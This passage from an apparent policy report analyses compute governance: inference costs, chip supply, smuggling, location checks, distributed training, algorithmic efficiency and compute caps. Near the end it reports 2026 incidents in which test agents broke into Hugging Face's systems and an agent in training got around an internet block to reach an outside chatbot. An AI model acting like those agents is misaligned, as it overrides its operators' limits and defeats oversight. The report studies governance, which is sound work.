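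The person could rent the whole machine for an hour for $37, so cost is no obstacle. The firm would pay about $6,500 a year for each agent, which works day and night. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks for roughly 3 per cent of what a human would cost. The estimate is for tasks so long that the models succeed only about half the time. An employer still has to identify the failures, but at that price it can pay for many failed attempts.

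The state would struggle more to find the chips than the money. Chips were already scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 per cent of listings for the H100, an older relative of the H200, and 15 per cent for the newer B200, though not every seller reports its stock. The state would also need to power the chips. An eight-chip server draws about ten kilowatts, so 100,000 servers need about a gigawatt before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

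Computing cost protects against some harms much better than others. Someone who wants help with one pathogen or one piece of malware might need a few days of inference, which almost anyone can afford. Reading every message a population sends, or running fraudulent conversations with millions of people, takes far more chips. The governments and companies with the most chips can still do these things, so the cost of computing does little to protect people from their own government.

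### Why training is easier to control than use

At the ideal chip speed assumed earlier, an eight-chip machine that can run V4-Pro would need almost forty years to repeat the model's pre-training. A developer that wants a model within months therefore needs thousands of chips. These chips must combine their adjustments to the model after every training step, so they need very fast connections, and developers usually put them in one data centre or a few close together. Copies of a finished model do not have to exchange anything with each other, so their owner could run a thousand of them in separate buildings.

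A government that wants to control training can concentrate on a small number of large sites. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that monitoring only the largest or most sensitive deployments would not prevent the worst harms, because one copy of a model on one machine could help design a pathogen that spreads around the world.

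A cluster that has finished training a model can start running copies of it the same day. On the assumption above of 50 agents per machine, 10,000 H200s could run 62,500 agents. The world's supply of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Running that many would take roughly 27 million H200s on the same assumption. The supply of chips would still limit large-scale use, but the limit would be much higher.

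### Buying capability with longer inference

The amount of compute used on a task also affects how well a model performs it. With more compute, a model can reason longer before answering, or make many attempts and choose the best. Suppose it finds a certain software flaw in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. In the example above, running 50 agents for an hour costs $37.

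In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also has to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. An attacker can confirm many software flaws by making the program crash, whereas testing a pathogen design requires a laboratory.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "inference gain" for improvement that comes from using more computation to run a model. It cites a technique that let a model with four billion weights match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. More inference can make up for less training only within limits, but it narrows the gap between open models and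 the best hosted ones. Inference gain also means a developer's tests before release may underestimate what a user with more chips can achieve.

Longer inference makes limits on training less effective but limits on chips more important, because users need more compute to get the extra capability. Barnett notes that if a model became dangerous only after a great deal of inference, running it for that long might be feasible only on large clusters, which his proposed regime would already monitor.

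Some other improvements, which Goemans and colleagues call "systems gain", come from tools, instructions and ways of combining several agents, and need few extra chips. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, is a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown flaw in real software. Anyone who learns how such a system works can copy the design as freely as published weights. A third category, "asset gain", comes from things few people have, such as classified data or military hardware, and mainly helps governments.

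### How fast running costs are falling

Estimates of how quickly inference prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold.

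A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Emberson and Roodman later estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

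*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. List prices per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall during 2026. Zhu could not establish from the data whether the price per completed task had fallen. Zhu's index covers models across the market, while the other studies mostly follow the cheapest way to reach a particular score.

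The cheapest model matters more than the average one for the spread of dangerous capabilities, because attackers can choose it. Work that costs the firm in the example $32 million this year would cost between $3 million and $6 million next year on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, and about $19 million on Zhu's. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a user willing to switch models, but Zhu's index did not fall during 2026, which is a reason not to extend the older trend very far.

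These savings come largely from new models that do the same work with fewer operations. A user who keeps running the same model on the same chips gains much less. Sarı found that the median rent for the group of chips that includes the H200 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest group, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although the mix of listings changed and newer chips do more work per hour.

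The most capable models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running them on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold, while the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Users with large budgets therefore get the newest capabilities before everyone else.

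Epoch AI estimates, according to a copy of its analysis kept by Longterm Wiki, that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The delay may be somewhat longer for real work, because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. Once a dangerous capability fits on such a chip, restricting data centres no longer keeps it from individuals, though the restrictions still limit organisations that need thousands of copies.

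### Whether outsiders can detect AI computing

Sastry and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about hardware to Koonin, who thinks that inspectors would have nothing to look for. They call chips detectable because large AI projects need thousands of them and conspicuous supplies of power and cooling. Chips are also excludable, since an owner can cut off a user, and quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed. Finally, a few companies dominate chip production.

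Koonin is right that small-scale inference is hard to detect. Eight chips fit in one cabinet and use less electricity than many workshops. Training a model with 70 billion weights, which he gives as an example of undetectable training, is harder to hide. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Doing this in ten days would take more than 7,000 chips running at their theoretical maximum speed, and the company renting them out would know who was paying.

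Large data centres are also visible from outside. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world were as large as the one in Iowa associated with GPT-4's training, probably over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI has since used satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest AI sites. The number of large sites has grown, but Barnett still says most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few of them. A state could try to hide a cluster underground. Underground data centres exist, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer in one.

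Koonin points out that satellites cannot show what the chips inside a building are computing. Inspectors would need either access to the site or monitoring equipment that its owner could not secretly alter. Barnett thinks rivals might not trust such equipment. He suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but the state would then lose the income from running existing models. For the largest clusters, getting a government to admit inspectors is therefore harder than finding the building.

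### Smuggled chips and location checks

Chips are easier to hide when they are scattered. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some relabelled with a fake company's name.

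If all 140,000 chips were H200s, they could run 875,000 of the agents in the example above. If one owner connected them all, they could also repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about a day at the ideal speed. But the chips probably went to many buyers, so a single large training run is less likely. Smuggling on this scale would most undermine a policy meant to keep every dangerous model out of a country.

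Barnett worries that smuggled chips leave no reliable sales records for inspectors to follow. He adds that governments expecting a limit might secretly stockpile chips, or refuse to let anyone count the chips at their military sites.

A location check could help with chips sold from now on. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem closer only by extracting the key.

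The owner can also disconnect the chip. Regulators would then know that it was missing but not where it was, unless the chip needed regular permission to keep working. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. An honest customer might install it to find stolen equipment, but a smuggler would not. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported AI chips.

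### Training spread over many sites

Developers could also make training harder to find by dividing it among small clusters. The main obstacle is communication between the clusters. If each cluster sent one byte for every weight in V4-Pro, an exchange would take about three and a half hours over a gigabit connection. If the clusters exchanged data at every step of a 500,000-step training run, the exchanges would take about two centuries.

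Google DeepMind researchers reduced this problem in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same run would spend about five months on communication. Compressing the exchanged data would shorten this further. Training separately for longer between exchanges would too, but it can make the model worse.

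In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of V4-Pro's pre-training. Other groups have since started larger projects. INTELLECT-1 showed that the method works over the usual distances between countries, but it was far too small to show that anyone could train a leading model this way in secret.

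Each site also needs enough memory to train a whole copy of the model, or the sites have to exchange data much more often. Besides the weights, training stores the adjustments and a record of earlier ones, which can take ten bytes or more per weight. Training a whole copy of V4-Pro therefore takes more than 100 H200s at every site. Barnett describes limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one response. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for the regular exchanges of data, although a skilled developer might disguise them.

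Splitting a training run across several sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A group that spread 10,000 chips over 100 warehouses would still have to buy all of them. As distributed training improves, governments will therefore depend less on inspecting buildings and more on knowing who buys chips.

### How long the concentration of chip supply can last

Controls on purchases work because there are few sellers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chip design, based on figures from 2023 and earlier. Nvidia's lead is less secure because Google and Amazon now design their own chips, but TSMC makes those too.

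Much of this concentration would exist without government action. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a competitor would need hundreds of specialised suppliers. Governments do control who may buy the machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed ASML to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese factories can make advanced chips with older equipment, but less efficiently. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each one matched an H200, that would be a quarter of what the state in the example would need.

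China is trying to build the chipmaking machines it lacks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would take longer, so foreign suppliers will probably keep an important advantage into the early 2030s.

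Export controls prolong that advantage by denying China equipment, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers and fund those suppliers' research. Selling more chips to China would weaken that incentive but immediately give China more computing power. In January 2026 the United States allowed some sales of H200s to China under licence, so how much computing power reaches China depends partly on US decisions. If China develops a complete supply chain of its own, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to limit the world's supply of AI chips without China's agreement.

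## Falling training requirements and whether policy can slow them

Controls on chips limit how many operations a developer can perform, but researchers have been reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability for more than a decade. If they continue, a few cabinets of chips could eventually be enough to train a model as capable as one that requires a large data centre today.

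### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. They take the compute that the old method needs for some level of performance and divide it by the compute that the new method needs for the same level:

gain = C(old) ÷ C(new)

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) apply this to the transformer. The best earlier system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The smaller of the first two transformers did slightly better after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 23 times fewer.

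Most comparisons are less controlled. Sanderson and colleagues credit DeepSeek-V3 with a roughly 11-fold gain in training efficiency over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours and DeepSeek used 2.8 million for a model that was at least as good. But the two companies used different chips and training text, and DeepSeek changed several methods at once. Because a ratio like this includes the effect of better data as well as better algorithms, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in the 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

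### Estimates of the yearly gain

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law,

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra weights and extra data, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of "effective compute".

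By this calculation, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year that most people round to threefold. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, gives almost the same range.

Later estimates are mostly higher. In December 2025, Ho and different co-authors compared models across many benchmarks and estimated about 6-fold a year, with results ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold across model families, according to Epoch AI. Two other methods in the same paper gave 10-fold and 20-fold. The same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the figure at 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025.

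Aaron Scher, who did the MIRI analysis, grouped models by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and drew a line through those points. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on an average that used his own weights. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some connected only two models.

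A reader of the full version on LessWrong objected that Scher's result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose training is widely thought to have wasted compute. Scher removed both models and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the reader withdrew that objection. The reader still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and because newer models reason for longer, which moves some computation from training to inference. But the reader's central forecast for the following year was a 13-fold fall, which Scher also considered quite likely.

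The threefold and sixtyfold estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Scher measured catching up to a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, and most of their data predate the widespread use of such shortcuts.

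The estimates are also sensitive to an assumption most studies make, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, studies credit compute with some of the effect of methods and underestimate how fast methods improve, while they overestimate it if the best methods belong to developers with little compute. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that the error could be large, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what one of his own papers estimated.

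Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but researchers have so far run them only at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained new models with each combination, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Efficiency improved by only 1.57-fold a year from the oldest combination to the newest. Patel and Han expect larger models to have gained more, because many of the newer methods solve problems that appear only in large training runs.

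Better algorithms also cut the price of inference about threefold a year, and two papers disagree about whether this supports the threefold figure for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two figures as measurements that agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence, because distillation explains most of the saving in inference. The second view seems more plausible, since a small distilled model can be cheap to run even if its teacher was expensive to train.

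Ho's best guess, counting all kinds of training, is that requirements fall 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Followers and leaders

Cheaper training helps everyone who trains models, including the companies that already lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time.

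In their model, a developer who invests i dollars gets f_h(i) operations at current chip prices, and current methods turn those operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve from year to year. For instance, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion training a model, and a smaller company can spend $10 million. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the smaller company can match that model after about 3.2 years. By then the leader's $1 billion also goes a hundred times further, so the leader is still ahead as long as extra compute still improves its models.

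A dangerous capability is therefore likely to appear first at a few large companies, which a government can identify, and to reach other developers later. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this delay to require those companies to test their models, share what they learn and help build defences.

Leading companies lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy by almost nothing. Some harmful capabilities may have a similar ceiling. Once a small group can train a model that reliably helps make a pathogen, a better model at a leading company does not remove the danger unless the company uses it to develop a vaccine or another defence.

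In practice, followers do not have all the leaders' methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the compute developers needed for the same capability differed by up to 61-fold. It concludes that methods spread more slowly than people often assume. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs, but finds that private methods matter more for producing small, cheap models.

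Open weights shorten followers' wait much more than cheaper training does. Open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, so a follower who can download a comparable model has no reason to wait three years and train one. The access effect matters most for capabilities whose developers keep the weights private.

### How long a legal threshold lasts

Laws that set a compute threshold lose some of their effect as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁶ operations, and a law forbids unlicensed training runs above 10²⁴. At first no permitted run can produce the capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it is 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years, and it reaches the threshold when gᵗ = 100. The margin therefore lasts

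t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years.

A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters loses its effect in the same way. At the ideal chip speed used earlier, an eight-chip machine would need almost forty years to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training. After a forty-fold improvement in training efficiency, it could train an equally good model in about a year.

| Fall per year | Basis for the figure | Years for a 100-fold fall | Years for a 40-fold fall |
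|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, upper figure for catching up | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Which row applies depends partly on whom the law binds. If only one country sets a threshold, companies elsewhere can go on training larger models, and followers can learn from those models' answers, so the faster catch-up rates are relevant. Under a worldwide compute cap, nobody could legally train a stronger model for others to learn from. Developers could still distil existing models to reproduce their capabilities with less compute, but distillation alone would not take them beyond what those models could do. How soon someone reached a new capability below the cap would depend on progress in methods and data, which is slower. A global cap should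 therefore last longer than the catch-up estimates suggest, though nobody has measured how much longer.

*The Closing Window* claims that, without restrictions on research, a limit on training would restrain progress for only a few months. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A cap set at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous capability now requires would last almost seven months at the fastest rate and about two years at the slowest. His "few months" is therefore right only if progress is very fast or the cap is set only slightly below the dangerous level. It is quite possible that a cap would be set that close, because nobody knows in advance how much compute a dangerous capability will take.

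Whether regulators need to raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. Some laws use a threshold to identify the leading developers rather than to block a particular capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so regulators would have to raise such a threshold or it would soon cover many developers who are no longer near the front. As training requirements fall, they would have to lower a threshold meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, so a single number cannot serve both purposes.

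Legislators can let an agency adjust the threshold, but the agency cannot lower it indefinitely. Each reduction covers more universities and ordinary businesses, many of which will have no interest in dangerous capabilities. Barnett describes the end point as a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics chip. No threshold would help at that point, because a government would have to license home computers to enforce it.

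### Whether the fall is steady

All these calculations assume that the rate stays constant. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers with older components in place of modern ones and measured how much more compute the models needed.

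Most of the tested changes gave less than a twofold gain on their own. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, which includes the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

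Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that some inventions reduce compute needs by a larger factor in larger training runs. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a better level, which took more training for both, it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient.

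Another change depends on scale in a similar way. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting the balance adds a factor of 3.7 at the same scale, and everything else adds 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale:

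ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. The reconstruction itself is still 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000.

The evidence for this is limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, less than a fifty-thousandth of V4-Pro's. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extend the line by a factor of about 100,000. A small error in its slope would greatly change the result, but when they varied the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. It is also possible that nobody has worked out how to train a large LSTM well, since researchers abandoned the design before they had much compute.

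If the finding holds, the smooth yearly rate is partly a by-product of growing compute budgets. Developers kept using more compute, and each increase made the transformer look better compared with the LSTM, even in years when nobody invented anything important. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate depends heavily on the comparison. Modern mixture-of-experts models gain 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays constant at about twofold. Small developers have benefited much less than large ones. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have given only a 20-fold gain over a decade in which Moore's law alone would have given 32-fold.

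Better data could explain some of what remains. Patel and Han attribute a 12-fold gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to model design over six years. The early text collection contained web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a program to select the passages that most improve a model. These gains may be smaller in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They may also run out, because the collections are mostly selected from the same archive of web pages. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

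A government that stopped the growth of training runs would therefore probably slow the measured gain in efficiency too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, cautions that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for such methods while their budgets grew every year. Under a cap, they would look for methods that work best below it instead.

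### Whether compute caps would slow discovery

Researchers also need compute to invent and test new methods, and Barnett (2025) estimated how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the operations in its experiments. He also recorded how much hardware the researchers had.

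He then considered two kinds of compute cap, one on the total operations a researcher may use in a period and the other on the number of chips a researcher may have. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under either an operations cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in about three days at ideal speed. Both caps are so strict that nobody obeying them could train anything close to a current commercial model.

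Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Several of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so the researchers knew without training a model that the answers would be the same. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing a model's weights, their adjustments and the record of earlier adjustments among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

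Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. He also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow research in rival countries, which already have enough chips for it. His count may overstate the effect of a cap, since researchers with a small compute budget would plan their experiments more carefully or run their chips for longer.

Other omissions point the opposite way. He counted only the experiments that appeared in the final papers, and left out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. He had no data on the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. He also left out post-training, for which developers now use much more compute than they did for the models in his sample. The failed attempts could matter a great deal, because many methods look good in small experiments and disappoint in large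 ones, as Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described, according to Epoch AI. A researcher under a strict cap might invent a valuable method and be unable to tell it from the disappointing ones.

Compute use has also grown, rising about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continued, the median for these innovations would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, and a cap well below the size of today's largest training runs would start to restrict such work. However, the growth doesn't prove that new ideas need more compute, since researchers may use more simply because their employers have more.

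Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods by training small language models of two sizes. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps mostly in large runs. Together, the compute-independent methods gave a gain of up to 3.5, even in these small models. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. The researchers conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot stop all of it.

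Sanderson's and Gundlach's teams agree that the gain from the transformer depends on scale, but they disagree about the mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant factor of two. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at about sevenfold and say that the design helps mainly in very large models. Neither team tested it at the scale where companies use it.

The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips and, by Barnett's estimate, about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the experiments in their paper. One H100 could do the same work in eleven hours at ideal speed, so a compute cap would hardly have delayed the invention. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold with the compute of 2017 and several times that with the compute of 2023. A cap that froze training runs at the 2017 level would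 therefore have let the idea spread but kept developers from most of its later benefit. Export controls seem to be having a similar effect. DeepSeek's researchers have published several important methods, yet the company's chief executive has said that its problem is the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The effect of a compute cap therefore depends on where a government sets it. With a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, researchers could do nearly everything on Barnett's list and test their ideas in fairly large runs, so efficiency would keep improving, though probably more slowly than now. A cap low enough to obstruct this research would also prohibit most commercial training, and few governments would accept that unless they were already badly frightened.

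### Restricting research

A government that wanted the gains to stop would have to restrict research as well as training. The regime Barnett describes in *The Closing Window* would limit research on general-purpose capabilities and on training across many sites, but not research on narrower systems. It would keep a register of researchers and have inspectors interview them regularly about their work. He thinks this could be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme would struggle to hide their disappearance.

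Researchers could also move to a country that refuses inspections. Governments might refuse to open classified programmes, and a government with no such programme would struggle to prove that it had none. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their mistrust. Inspecting research would be harder, because an interviewer has to judge whether a mathematician is leaving something out, while the START inspectors could count missiles and launchers. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a register of human researchers will be of little use.

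The forbidden research would also be hard to define. If Patel and Han are right about data, much of the gain has come from choosing better text, which looks much like ordinary data cleaning. A hospital that finds a cheaper way to train a model on medical records may have found a method that works for any model. In the United States, a ban on publishing such results would also face the First Amendment objections that encryption researchers raised in the 1990s.

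Rationing compute would be less intrusive. In his 2025 paper, Barnett suggests an allowance of, for example, 10²¹ operations a month, which a state could enforce through a central cloud service or counters built into the chips. Eight H100s would use that up in about a day and a half. Researchers could still work on whatever they liked, but would have to choose which ideas to test.

Restrictions that only partly worked would still be useful. If they reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 10-fold to 3-fold, the 100-fold margin in the earlier example would last 4.2 years instead of 2. They could not raise the requirement again, because published methods would still work. In this report's terms, past efficiency gains are fixed, but the pace of further gains is contingent on budgets, chips and what researchers are allowed to do.

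### The pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted some of their training in 2026 without any law requiring it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

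OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company ended that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

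These pauses suggest that a leading company can stop despite competition. OpenAI delayed its most important training run while its rivals were free to continue. But it paused because it had lost control of its own agents, which could have exposed it to lawsuits and new regulation, so pausing may have been in its commercial interest. The summer pauses lasted only weeks. The companies chose what to pause, and no outside body had the power to check that they had stopped.

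The pauses also provide almost no evidence about whether policy can slow efficiency gains. The companies stopped particular kinds of training but did not announce a halt to research on better methods. Even if all such research had stopped for two weeks, the lost improvement would have been about 4 per cent if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 9 per cent if it grows tenfold. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 2-fold to 50-fold, so a change that small could not be detected.

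### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Also in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for more lasting arrangements. They wanted the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that their employers were close to automating AI research completely and that this would be dangerous. The letter does not say when governments should use these tools to slow development.

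The signatories know the work better than most outsiders, and a call to restrain their own employers could cost them money. But the letter gives little evidence for its claims and does not define pacing. IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter and found some support for the claim that automation is advancing quickly, but less evidence about how much that would speed up AI progress.

IFP proposes that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so someone who wants training requirements to stop falling would find the proposal too weak. Companies would find it easier to accept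 than a halt, because they could keep earning money from their chips.

Rival governments would need a way to check such an arrangement. IFP recommends prize competitions, test sites for monitoring equipment and a demonstration data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. It also recommends giving CAISI, the American testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Monitoring equipment could show how a company divides its chips between training and serving customers. It would be much less useful for finding small experiments, and half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed no more than eight modern chips.

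## Knowledge of how to build AI

A government that cannot find small experiments might try to control what researchers know. Some of this knowledge is in published methods, and some is in methods that companies keep secret. The rest is tacit knowledge, which, like the ability to ride a bicycle, comes from practice and cannot be fully put into words.

### Whether a technology can be forgotten

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, so if every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to repeat much of the original work, even if it had the documents.

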